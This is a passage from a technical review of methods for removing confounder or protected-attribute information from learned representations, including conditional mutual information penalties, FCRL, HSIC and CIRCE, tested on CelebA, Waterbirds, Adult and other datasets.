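| Age (race) | 0.019; 16.9% | 0.017; 18.6% | 0.004; 18.5% | 0.015; 18.8% | 0.002; 19.3% |

Adding the penalty to ordinary training or Group DRO lowered Cobias and raised worst-group accuracy in all ten comparisons. Any drop in average accuracy was small. For hair colour, it fell from 95.1% to 94.5% with ordinary training and from 94.2% to 94.0% with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.4%, which is possible because the test set contains far more of the rare combinations than the training set.

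The gains were large for hair colour, pale skin and birds. They were tiny for smiling, where ordinary training already did well in every group, and small for age, where the best method classified fewer than one in five images correctly in the worst group.

Cobias is a poor guide to which method performs best on the worst group. For hair colour, Group DRO alone beat the penalty alone by ten points even though it left Cobias almost unchanged. Label noise matched the penalty on hair colour with more than twice the Cobias, and beat it by five points on pale skin. When added to Group DRO, label noise reached 84.0% on hair colour with a Cobias of 0.270, close to the penalty's 85.4% with a Cobias of 0.045. The penalty was far ahead of label noise only on Waterbirds.

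Small differences in these results may be due to chance. The worst group for hair colour is presumably blond men, and the CelebA test set has only 180 of them, so an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Seo and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

In another experiment, the people in the training and test images also differed in age or build. When networks learned to classify hair colour from older faces and were tested on young ones, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 43.5% to 79.7%, compared with 68.1% for Group DRO and 78.6% for the two combined. When they learned from slim people and were tested on chubby ones, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 29.5% to 54.2%, but Group DRO reached 67.6% and the combination 69.7%. The theory behind the penalty doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that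 images of people with the same hair colour and gender have the same distribution in training and in use.

### The size of β, and penalising outputs instead

Seo and colleagues varied β for hair colour, starting from ordinary training:

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 53.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Unbiased accuracy | 84.1% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 87.3% |
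| Cobias | 0.435 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.046 |

Cobias kept falling as β grew, but worst-group accuracy peaked at β = 5. The drop from β = 5 to β = 10 amounts to only about three more misclassified images of blond men, though a peak is plausible because a heavy penalty can also remove useful information. The β = 5 column is identical to the main result, so the sweep appears to use the same test images. If Seo and colleagues chose β from this table, the main result is slightly optimistic.

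They also compared penalising the features with penalising only the network's output. The output penalty is a weaker requirement and is enough for separation, but it gave lower worst-group accuracy than the feature penalty, at 62.7% against 67.4% for hair colour and 60.8% against 68.7% for pale skin. Cobias was also about two to three times as high with the output penalty, but that comparison favours the feature penalty because Cobias measures exactly what the feature penalty reduces.

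Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that features are the better target. The output penalty may instead have needed a larger β, because the output cannot carry more information about gender than the features do. They report only one setting for each.

### How far to trust Cobias

Cobias is the difference between two lower bounds, both estimated with the same family of critics that trains the encoder. If the penalised features encode gender in a form that these critics do not detect, Cobias falls even though the information remains. The score can also be too high or too low because it subtracts one lower bound from another.

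An independent result gives a rough check on the Cobias of 0.482 for ordinary training. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier to identify the background of Waterbirds images from the features of a larger network, ResNet-50. The classifier was right at least 91.4% of the time in every group, which implies a CMI of at least 0.40 nats, consistent with the Cobias.

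The penalised features need a separate check because the encoder was trained against a critic. A Cobias of 0.107 nats on Waterbirds, if correct, means that no classifier could identify the background from the features and the bird type with more than about 73% accuracy. Training a strong new classifier would test this directly, but Seo and colleagues do not report doing so. They show a two-dimensional map of the features for images of blond people, in which men and women form separate clusters after ordinary training but mix after training with the penalty. This is encouraging, but such a map discards most of the detail in the features.

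The scores on FairFace look suspiciously low. Seo and colleagues attribute them to the dataset's balanced mix of races, but balance reduces I(Y;C) and does not by itself reduce I(Z;C|Y). Backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set are also balanced, yet Cobias there is 0.482. A network trained on balanced data gains less from using race, but 0.019 nats out of a possible 1.95 would mean that features computed from a face reveal almost nothing about race. The features may contain more information about race than the critics detected.

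The best evidence for the penalty is therefore the improvement in worst-group accuracy, which doesn't depend on any critic.

### Stronger baselines and last-layer retraining

Group DRO can do much better than it did in these experiments. With a ResNet-50 and careful tuning, Sagawa and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA hair colour, compared with 72.4% and 77.6% for Seo and colleagues' version. The larger network may account for part of the gap and stronger regularisation for the rest. Seo and colleagues' Group DRO remained below the tuned version even with the penalty added, so it is unclear whether the penalty would improve a well-tuned baseline. Results for ordinary training also vary widely. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% across its experiments on the two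 datasets.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) posed a bigger challenge by turning the last-layer result itself into a method, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on validation images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as good as tuned Group DRO. The method needs confounder labels only for the validation images (about 20,000 in CelebA), not for all 162,770 training images.

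Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the fault lies in how the last layer weights the features, not in the features themselves. In one experiment, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird type always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds often overrode that evidence.

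Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether Group DRO produces better features. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%, but after last-layer retraining the scores were 90% and 91.1%, so Group DRO's advantage came almost entirely from its last layer. This supports the explanation Seo and colleagues had suggested for why Group DRO had both high Cobias and high worst-group accuracy.

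These results weaken the case for the penalty when the goal is one accurate classifier and some balanced data are available. They matter less when other people will build new predictors on the same features, because last-layer retraining leaves the confounder in those features, and a predictor trained on skewed data could use it. Neither study included an encoder trained with a CMI penalty, so the results don't show whether its features would have been better.

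Later work also gives evidence that removing the confounder from the features helps. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to give similar features to images with the same outcome but different confounder values, an aim close to that of the conditional penalty. They guessed the confounder values from the predictions of an ordinary network. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. They also compared four ways of choosing which images to pull together and push apart. On Waterbirds, as the estimated mutual information between features and background fell from 0.48 to 0.16, 0.02 and 0.002, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.3% to 82.2%, 86.1% and 88.5%. The pattern on CelebA was similar but less regular. These estimates are of I(Z;C) rather than I(Z;C|Y), and the methods differed in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that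 removing the information caused the gains.

The datasets have become less informative. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA by retraining the last layer of a much stronger pretrained network. A version of that network with slightly different pretraining reached 94% on Waterbirds before its encoder had trained on any Waterbirds images, and only 94.3% afterwards, probably because its pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird. The team advises against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

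Success on one of these datasets is also weak evidence of success elsewhere. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. They consider both datasets reasonably valid by their statistical criteria, but argue against using CelebA for benchmarking because its binary gender labels, which outside annotators assigned, reinforce harmful views about gender.

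## Census and health records: contrastive bounds and hidden bias

Seo and colleagues trained against a lower bound, so they could not tell how much information about gender their critics had missed. Gupta and colleagues built their training method, the Fair Contrastive Representation Learner (FCRL), on an upper bound instead and tested it on census and health records. In their setting, one organisation converts people's records into a representation Z, and other organisations train classifiers on it. The confounder C is a protected attribute such as gender. They want to ensure that no classifier trained on Z can select one group much more often than another.

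They measure this with the parity gap, the difference in selection rates between two groups:

Δ = |P(Ŷ=1|C=1) − P(Ŷ=1|C=0)|

A gap of zero is demographic parity, so FCRL penalises I(Z;C) rather than I(Z;C|Y). It uses conditional information in two other places.

### The objective, term by term

FCRL chooses the encoder that maximises

I(Y;Z|C) − β·I(Z;C)

The reward, I(Y;Z|C), is the information Z adds about the outcome Y once the protected attribute C is known. The more obvious reward, I(Y;Z), also counts information about Y that comes from C, so it conflicts with the penalty when Y and C are associated. In the coin example, where C agrees with Y 90% of the time, setting Z = C gives a reward of 0.531 bits under I(Y;Z) and zero under I(Y;Z|C).

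To estimate the reward, FCRL trains a predictor that receives both Z and C. For the penalty, it uses the noisy-encoder bound from the section on variational bounds. This is the encoder's divergence from a standard normal distribution, which bounds I(Z;X), minus an InfoNCE estimate of I(Z;X|C), for which a critic matches records to representations within each group. Training then minimises

prediction loss + β · [divergence − λ · InfoNCE estimate]

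The bracketed expression is an upper bound on I(Z;C) when λ = 1, but Gupta and colleagues chose λ = 2 after trying values from 0.2 to 5.

### From information to selection rates

Their main theorem connects the penalty to the parity gap. If a fraction π of people belong to one of two groups, every classifier that uses only Z satisfies

I(Z;C) ≥ (1 − π)·f(πΔ) + π·f((1 − π)Δ)

Information is measured in nats, and f is an increasing function approximately equal to v²/2 when v is small. The right-hand side increases with Δ, so an upper bound on I(Z;C) also bounds the gap.

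The proof has two steps. First, a classifier's selection rates can differ between groups only if the distributions of Z differ, so Δ is at most the sum of the absolute differences between p(z|C=0) and p(z|C=1). Second, I(Z;C) is the average divergence of each group's distribution from the overall distribution, and a standard inequality gives a lower bound on this average in terms of the same sum.

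The first step is looser than necessary, because the gap cannot exceed half that sum. Half the sum is the total variation distance, which *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses as its starting point. The theorem therefore holds with 2Δ in place of Δ. For two equal groups and 0.02 nats of information, this lowers the limit on the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. The tighter limit is almost exact, since a yes-or-no decision that matches the group 60% of the time has a gap of 0.2 and carries 0.0201 nats.

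Even so, the guarantees are useful only when I(Z;C) is very small. If 68% of people belong to one group, roughly as in the census data, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires I(Z;C) below 0.0044 nats. With more than two groups, the theorem becomes I(Z;C) ≥ f(αΔ), where α is the share of the smallest group. For nine groups, α is at most one ninth, so the theorem as stated does not limit the gap once I(Z;C) exceeds 0.0062 nats.

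The same proof works within each outcome, so a small I(Z;C|Y) limits the differences in true and false positive rates. The limit is looser for a rare outcome, which contributes little to the average. Gupta and colleagues left this conditional version for future work.

### Results on Adult and Heritage Health

The UCI Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census and has about 30,000 people for training and 15,000 for testing. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is gender. Heritage Health has about 40,000 patients for training and 11,000 for testing. Its outcome is based on the Charlson Index, which indicates a patient's chance of surviving ten years, and the protected attribute is age, divided into nine bands.

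Every method compressed each record into eight features. Gupta and colleagues trained each encoder at many penalty strengths, froze it, and trained a small neural network on the features to predict the outcome. They repeated this last step five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap.

They compared whole curves of accuracy against gap by calculating the area of the combinations each method could reach. They then divided this area by that of an ideal classifier, which knows every true label and changes just enough of them to meet each limit on the gap. The maximum score is 1, which no real classifier is likely to approach.

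| Method | How it limits information about C | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | Contrastive bound | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| MIFR | Loose upper bound and an adversary | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| CVIB | Reconstruction-based bound | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | Adversary | 0.155 | Handles two groups only |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Adversary | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Adversary and a mask | 0.087 | 0.156 |

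FCRL also came first with four other types of classifier. Its score on Adult varied from 0.246 to 0.327, while LAFTR's fell from 0.264 with a support vector machine to 0.089 with a random forest. One would expect this drop if LAFTR's adversary had missed information that a random forest could find.

The comparison with MIFR, Song and colleagues' method, is less direct than it appears in the table, because MIFR trains its encoder without outcome labels so that the features can serve many tasks, while FCRL uses the labels. MIFR's upper bound also penalises all information about the record. On Adult, MIFR was competitive at small gaps but could not reach FCRL's accuracy when larger gaps were allowed. The number of settings tried also affects the comparison, because an extra setting can increase a method's area but not reduce it. Gupta and colleagues tried about 30 settings for FCRL and ten each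 for LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL, but Adversarial Forgetting scored lowest on Adult despite having 90.

Two further experiments on Adult, with λ = 1, tested parts of the design. The first replaced InfoNCE with a decoder that reconstructs the record from Z and C. Predictions from the features remained accurate, but the parity gaps were large, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to reconstruction requiring most of the record's detail. The second replaced I(Y;Z|C) with I(Y;Z) as the reward. The gap could still be reduced, but with a greater loss of accuracy than under the conditional reward, which reduced it sharply with only a slight loss.

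Training a separate encoder for every β takes a lot of compute. Gupta and colleagues instead changed β in small steps and fine-tuned the same encoder for 20 epochs each time. On Adult, this gave equally good results with 780 epochs of training instead of 6,000.

### Bias that rescaling reveals

MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting scored poorly, which contradicted the papers that introduced them. Those papers had reported near-perfect invariance on Adult with almost no loss of accuracy. Their evidence for invariance was that a newly trained classifier could not predict gender from the features.

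Gupta and colleagues repeated this test using a classifier with the same architecture as the training adversary. It could not predict gender from the original features. After they standardised the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the same architecture predicted gender easily. Some of these supposedly fair representations led to larger parity gaps than a network trained without a fairness constraint.

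For example, suppose 68% of people are men, and a single feature is 0.001 for every man and −0.001 for every woman. The feature determines gender, so I(Z;C) is 0.627 nats, the highest possible value. A logistic classifier that ignores the feature classifies everyone as a man, with log-odds of 0.754, and is right 68% of the time. To classify the women correctly, it needs a weight above 754 on the feature, but training starts with small weights and may stop long before reaching that value. With a weight of 1, the classifier gives a lower bound of only 0.0004 nats. After standardisation, a weight of about 0.52 is enough to classify everyone correctly.

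The lower bound is valid throughout but far below the true value. An encoder trained to reduce the bound can do so by shrinking the feature, which removes no information. A conditional penalty, which also gives the adversary the outcome, would not prevent this.

The method in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) makes such shrinking easy. It multiplies each feature by a mask value between 0 and 1, and the adversary's gradients reach only the network that computes the mask. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that in exact arithmetic this scaling loses information only when the mask is 0, but argue that rounding errors erase small features in practice. But floating-point numbers keep about the same number of significant digits over a huge range of sizes, so multiplying a feature by 0.001 erases almost nothing.

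Gupta and colleagues added batch normalisation, which roughly standardises the inputs, to MaxEnt-ARL's adversary, but the results barely changed. The encoder could apparently still hide information from the adversary.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, searched for hidden information on a much larger scale. They trained eight methods on six datasets, fitting about 225,000 models. They then used automated machine learning, which tries many classifiers and ways of preprocessing the data, to predict the protected attribute from the features. This step took another 110,000 fits. When the penalty was strong, methods that add noise to the features or round them to a few levels mostly hid the attribute. With the other methods, the classifiers still predicted it well above chance at many or all penalty strengths. One adversarially trained network made fair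 decisions on criminal-justice records even though its features revealed the attribute.

Cerrato and colleagues also prove that if every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, then I(Z;C) = I(X;C), so the network removes no information about C. They state this for all deterministic networks with one-to-one activation functions, such as the sigmoid, but the weights must also keep different inputs distinct. A layer whose weights are all zero, for example, removes all information about C. The theorem does not cover the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, but an adversarially trained ReLU network also did not consistently remove the information.

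FCRL's noise protects it from simple rescaling. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a feature of ±0.001 is practically undetectable. The encoder could shrink the noise to 0.001, but the divergence for that feature would then rise to 6.4 nats. InfoNCE would not offset this increase, because the feature has the same average value for everyone in a group and so does not help match records to representations.

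### Testing the guarantee

FCRL's choice of λ = 2 means that the quantity it minimises is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on I(Z;C). If every estimate were exact, the bracket in the training objective would be

I(Z;X) − 2·I(Z;X|C) = I(Z;C) − I(Z;X|C)

With λ = 2, the penalty I(Z;X) − λI(Z;X|C) is lower than I(Z;C) by I(Z;X|C), the information Z carries about the record X beyond the protected attribute C. It can therefore reward features that reveal C. Suppose C is a fair coin, and Z is a binary feature of the record that agrees with C 80% of the time. Then I(Z;X) = 1 bit and I(Z;X|C) = 0.722 bits. With λ = 1 the penalty is 0.278 bits, the true I(Z;C), but with λ = 2 it is −0.444 bits. Keeping this feature would then lower the loss even if it were useless for predicting the outcome.

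In practice, the divergence estimate is usually too high and the InfoNCE estimate too low. Both errors raise the penalty, so doubling the weight may partly correct for them. The parity gap on Adult fell as β increased, so FCRL can reduce the gap, but the value it minimises cannot be used in the theorem to guarantee a particular limit. A researcher could recalculate the bound with λ = 1 after training, but the bound would have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a nat to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

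Jovanović and colleagues object more broadly that theorems of this kind bound the gap by a quantity that nobody can calculate for a neural encoder. Their alternative, FARE, uses a decision tree to sort records into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. Counting the members of each group in each cell then gives an upper bound on the gap that holds with 95% confidence for every classifier. This does not work with continuous features, because they can encode the attribute in differences too fine for counting to detect.

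On Heritage Health, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 0.262, below the certified limit of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a network with no fairness constraint. Jovanović and colleagues also tested how well representations transferred to five new outcomes. For one of these outcomes, none of the FCRL representations they trained kept the gap at or below 0.05.

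### When the reward depends on knowing C

FCRL's reward has a weakness of its own. Expanding I(Z;Y,C) in both possible orders gives

I(Y;Z|C) = I(Y;Z) + I(Z;C|Y) − I(Z;C)

The reward therefore includes I(Z;C|Y), the quantity that a conditional penalty reduces. An encoder can increase the reward by increasing this term, without making Z more useful by itself.

The extreme case is synergy, where two variables predict a third only in combination. Let X and C be independent fair coins, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. If Z = X, the reward is 1 bit and the penalty is 0, the best possible score at every β. But a classifier given only Z is right half the time. If the encoder received C as well as X, it could output Y, which is also independent of C. This representation would predict Y perfectly but get the same score, so maximizing the objective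 does not favor it over Z = X.

Gupta and colleagues point out that such data would not need a fair representation, since X is already independent of C. They justify the reward by its results. Milder synergy could occur in health records. If the healthy range of a blood test depends on age, FCRL's predictor can use the test result correctly during training because it also receives age, but a later classifier that receives only Z may not be able to.

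### The same two terms in a recommender system

Synergy is harmless if the predictor always has access to C, as it does in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the same reward and penalty to recommend songs and videos. X is an item, Y is the user's response, and C describes the user. The training data contain only items that an earlier recommender selected, so features that don't affect the response can still be associated with particular kinds of user. An unconditional penalty suits this task because the item helps to cause the response, as in Wang and Veitch's example of helpful reviews.

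Felekis and colleagues divide an item into a part that affects the response and a part that does not. The second part contains some information about the user, but it adds nothing about the response once the first part and the user are known. Removing it leaves the reward unchanged and lowers the penalty, which improves the objective at every positive β. If β is too large, the encoder also loses useful information, because the features that users respond to may also be associated with C. Felekis and colleagues recommend using the largest β that keeps performance on ordinary validation data within a chosen tolerance.

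Their theory uses an upper bound related to CLUB, but their experiments trained against InfoNCE, a lower bound, because it was easier to add to Spotify's existing system. They monitored the upper bound during training, and its final value was at most a fifth of the lower bound for the ordinary model. Assuming both bounds were valid, they concluded that the information had fallen at least fivefold. However, the upper bound, like CLUB, is guaranteed to hold only with a perfect critic, so both estimates can fall while the information remains.

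The prediction results do not depend on a critic. One experiment used KuaiRand, a public dataset of video recommendations, with 27,285 users and 7,583 videos. Felekis and colleagues simulated clicks from the real user and video features. They added a shortcut feature that had no effect on clicks but was associated in the training data with how readily a user clicked. The table gives the AUC averaged over 100 runs. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random clicked video above a random unclicked one.

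| Training method | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7249 | 0.6914 |
| DCCL, another debiasing method | 0.7248 | 0.6912 |
| With the penalty | 0.7218 | 0.7212 |
| Training with a randomised shortcut | 0.7243 | 0.7243 |

The penalty reduced performance on familiar data by 0.003. It achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from randomising the shortcut during training, but randomising requires knowing which feature is the shortcut. The test suits the penalty well because C contains all the user features that drive the shortcut.

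Felekis and colleagues also tested the penalised model live on Spotify's personalised playlists, with millions of users. It performed about as well as the existing model on logged data. Over two weeks of live use, it increased track streams by 0.75% (95% confidence interval 0.54% to 0.96%) and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. They describe these gains as similar in size to those from the previous complete rebuild of the ranking system. The test compared only these two models, so it does not show whether another form of regularisation would have worked as well.

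## Kernel and distance measures in place of information, from coloured digits to six datasets

A critic or adversary can train too slowly to track changes in the encoder, and the penalty then misses information about the confounder. Some researchers therefore keep the goal I(Z;C|Y) = 0 but measure dependence with a fixed formula that needs no second network. The formula compares pairs of cases to check whether those with similar features also tend to have similar confounder values. It works with continuous variables and vectors.

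The same conditional penalty can be built with different measures of dependence. In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) built it in three ways. The first estimates CMI itself by smoothing each batch into probability densities. The second uses a kernel measure, which scores similarity between cases. The third trains two networks to transform the features and the confounder so that they correlate as strongly as possible after subtracting what the outcome predicts linearly. Reimers and colleagues warn that small samples disturb conditional measures more than unconditional ones. This matters in training because each update uses a single batch.

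### Similarity between pairs of cases

The best-known kernel measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For a batch of n cases,

HSIC(Z,C) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of cases i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the similarity between their confounder values. The tilde means each table of similarities has been centred so that every row and column averages zero. HSIC is large when pairs with unusually similar features also have unusually similar confounder values. With Gaussian kernels, its population value is zero exactly when Z and C are independent.

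HSIC is not measured in bits and its size depends on the bandwidth, so a small value doesn't limit differences in error rates the way a small CMI does. A badly chosen bandwidth can also hide the confounder. For example, the feature described earlier is 0.001 for every man and −0.001 for every woman. With σ = 1, the similarity between a man and a woman is 0.999998, so HSIC is almost zero even though the feature identifies sex exactly. Reimers and colleagues reduce this risk by basing the bandwidth on the average distance between cases in the batch.

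### Three digits in twelve colours

Galstyan and colleagues tested an HSIC penalty on handwritten 5s, 6s and 9s. They drew twelve random colours, each a vector of 50 numbers instead of the usual three, and multiplied every image by one of them. The training images used six of the colours, two for each digit. There were three test sets:

- familiar colours, where each digit has the same colours as in training;
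- new colours, where the digits have the six colours that training left out;
- swapped colours, where each digit has colours that belonged to a different digit in training.

The encoder was a small convolutional network that turned each image into 180 features, and a linear classifier predicted the digit from them. The penalty was HSIC(C,[Z,Y]), where C is the colour index and [Z,Y] joins the features and the label into one vector.

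Without the penalty, the network learned to recognise digits by their colour. It reached 100% accuracy on familiar colours, sometimes beat guessing on new colours, and always did worse than guessing on swapped colours.

With the penalty, training went through two phases. At first, accuracy rose together on all three test sets, to as much as 95%, and stayed there for a while. Then the network began to use colour, and accuracy rose to 100% on familiar colours but fell on the other two sets. A larger β or a smaller learning rate lengthened the first phase. With a large enough β and the smaller of two learning rates, the second phase did not begin within the 100 epochs of training.

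The second phase is consistent with the theory, because these digits lack overlap and a network that looks up the digit from its colour has a CMI of zero. The long first phase must therefore depend on how the kernel penalty and the network interact during training.

Galstyan and colleagues also tried the unconditional penalty, HSIC(C,Z). Its final results were similar, but it started more slowly, taking up to 30 epochs to pass 90% on all three test sets. They suggest that the prediction loss and the unconditional penalty conflict, because features that identify the digit also reveal something about its colour. HSIC(C,Z) rose towards the end of the first phase, which fits this explanation.

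### A penalty without a chain rule

The chain rule lets Galstyan and colleagues minimise the joint information I(Z,Y;C) instead of the CMI. They then replace the joint information with HSIC(C,[Z,Y]), which has no equivalent chain rule, without showing that the same representations minimise both quantities.

The gap matters because the joint information reaches its lowest possible value, I(Y;C), exactly when the CMI is zero. HSIC(C,[Z,Y]), however, can fall below HSIC(C,Y), as the coins from the first section show. If the kernel is 1 when two values match exactly and 0 otherwise, HSIC is the sum of the squared differences between the joint probabilities and those expected under independence.

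| Representation | CMI (bits) | HSIC(C,[Z,Y]) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.160 |
| Y | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.469 | 0.205 |
| Y and an irrelevant coin | 0 | 0.080 |
| C and an irrelevant coin | 0.469 | 0.103 |

The first three rows are in the right order, but each irrelevant coin added to the representation halves the penalty, because fewer pairs of cases match. A representation that contains C and one such coin therefore has a lower penalty than Y alone, although it reveals the confounder completely. An encoder for handwriting could add plenty of irrelevant detail, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, it could also make every pair dissimilar by scaling up all its features.

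So the chain-rule argument no longer holds when a kernel or distance measure replaces mutual information. The penalty can still help in practice, since it is lower for Y than for C when both come with the same irrelevant detail. How the vector combines features and label also matters. If 180 features contribute much more to the distances than the label does, HSIC(C,[Z,Y]) is close to HSIC(C,Z), which may be why the two penalties gave similar results.

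When the outcome takes only a few values, a simple repair is to compute HSIC(Z,C) separately among the cases with each outcome and average the results. With Gaussian kernels, the population value of this average is zero exactly when the CMI is zero, and the argument no longer relies on a chain rule.

### Choosing a model without unbiased data

Galstyan and colleagues trained networks that ignored colour, but found no reliable way to identify these networks using only data like the training set. The table shows the accuracy of the best checkpoint across all settings for each test set they used to choose it.

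| Checkpoint chosen on | Familiar colours | New colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar colours | 100% | 79.8% | 34.3% |
| New colours | 96.0% | 96.4% | 95.9% |

Choosing the network by validation accuracy on familiar colours picked one from the second phase, and its accuracy on swapped colours was about the same as guessing among three digits. This result is expected. In the coin example, a classifier that follows the confounder scores 90% on familiar data and one that follows the blurred cue scores 80%, so choosing by validation accuracy would discard the classifier that the penalty was meant to produce.

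Adding the penalty to the validation loss gives a total that can be used to rank learning rates or checkpoints trained with the same β, but not to choose β or a kernel's bandwidth. Kavak and colleagues used this total in an earlier version of their work on DISCO, a penalty based on distances. Because the penalty is never negative, the lowest achievable total can only stay the same or rise as β grows, so choosing β this way would favour the smallest value. Choosing a bandwidth this way would favour one that fails to detect the dependence, because it gives a lower penalty.

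Giving each combination of outcome and confounder equal weight can reveal the shortcut, if every combination occurs in the validation data. The classifier that follows the confounder then scores 50%, while the one that follows the cue still scores 80%. This weighting needs enough examples of the rare combinations, and the coloured digits had none. Anyone training such a model has to obtain some data from elsewhere or fix β in advance on other grounds.

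### One regression before training

Computing HSIC within each outcome does not work when the outcome is continuous, because no two cases share exactly the same value. Earlier methods fitted a regression to estimate how the features depend on the outcome, and had to refit it on every batch because the features change throughout training. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) avoided this refitting in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* with a penalty called the Conditional Independence Regression Covariance, or CIRCE.

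The idea comes from a result that Daudin published in 1980. Take any function h(C,Y) whose average is zero at every value of Y. If Z and C are independent given Y, then for any function g(Z),

E[g(Z)·h(C,Y)] = 0

because the average of the product at each value of Y is the product of the averages, and the average of h is zero. Daudin proved that the converse also holds. If the equation is true for all such functions, then Z and C are independent given Y. Only h has to average zero at each value of Y, and h doesn't involve the features. A researcher can therefore do all the regression before training the network.

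CIRCE first turns each confounder value into a set of kernel features, which include curved functions of C as well as C itself. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, then predicts these kernel features from similar features of the outcome. This happens once, on data set aside for the purpose. What the regression fails to predict is the residual, the part of the confounder that the outcome does not explain. During training, the penalty for a batch of B cases is

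CIRCE = 1/(B(B − 1)) · Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ,zⱼ) · k(yᵢ,yⱼ) · rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the inner product of the residuals of cases i and j. It is positive when the two confounder values depart from expectation in a similar way. The penalty is large when such cases also have similar representations.

The factor k(yᵢ,yⱼ) prevents opposite associations from cancelling. In the earlier example, Y and C are independent coins and Z records whether they match. Z and C always agree when Y = 1 and always differ when Y = 0. Averaged over both outcomes, the covariance between Z and the residual of C is zero, although the CMI is 1 bit. The factor makes the penalty compare cases with similar outcomes, so the penalty detects the dependence.

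The main theorem is that the population value of CIRCE is zero exactly when Z and C are independent given Y, provided that the kernels are rich enough, as Gaussian kernels are. Pogodin and colleagues also show that in a favourable case, with a smooth relationship between outcome and confounder, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B + 1/M^¼, where M is the number of cases set aside for the regression. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many cases. A guarantee is possible here only because the smoothness assumption rules out the hidden decimal places behind Shah and Peters' impossibility result.

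A poor regression adds noise, and it can also make the penalty discourage accurate prediction, as an unconditional penalty does. If the regression misses part of how C depends on Y, that part remains in the residual, and any representation that predicts Y well will be associated with it.

### How CIRCE performed

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with two other penalties. HSCIC, an earlier conditional version of HSIC, needs three regressions, two of them on every batch. Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure (GCM) regresses both the features and the confounder on the outcome and checks whether the residuals are correlated.

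In two simulated tasks with one-dimensional variables, all three penalties made the predictions almost perfectly insensitive to the confounder but greatly increased the mean squared error, from 0.0002 to about 0.197 in one task and from 0.027 to about 1.17 in the other. Pogodin and colleagues had scaled the data to a variance of 1. If that included the outcome, the predictor in the second task was no more accurate than a constant, which would also be insensitive to the confounder.

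The methods performed differently when the variables had more dimensions. As the outcome grew from 2 dimensions to 20, HSCIC became less effective and finally failed completely. GCM still worked, but it lost more accuracy than CIRCE for the same degree of insensitivity.

The image experiments used dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes. The network had to predict a shape's vertical position, but it was likely to use the horizontal position as a shortcut because that was a less noisy guide to the answer in the training images. When the shortcut depended linearly on the recorded confounder, GCM and CIRCE performed about equally well, and both did better than HSCIC.

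In a harder version, a shape's horizontal position was Y + αC², with α a small constant and C symmetric around zero. A network that uses the horizontal position makes errors that vary with C². These errors have no linear correlation with C, so GCM misses them, but CIRCE's kernel features include nonlinear functions and can detect them. CIRCE did best, followed by HSCIC, and GCM did much worse.

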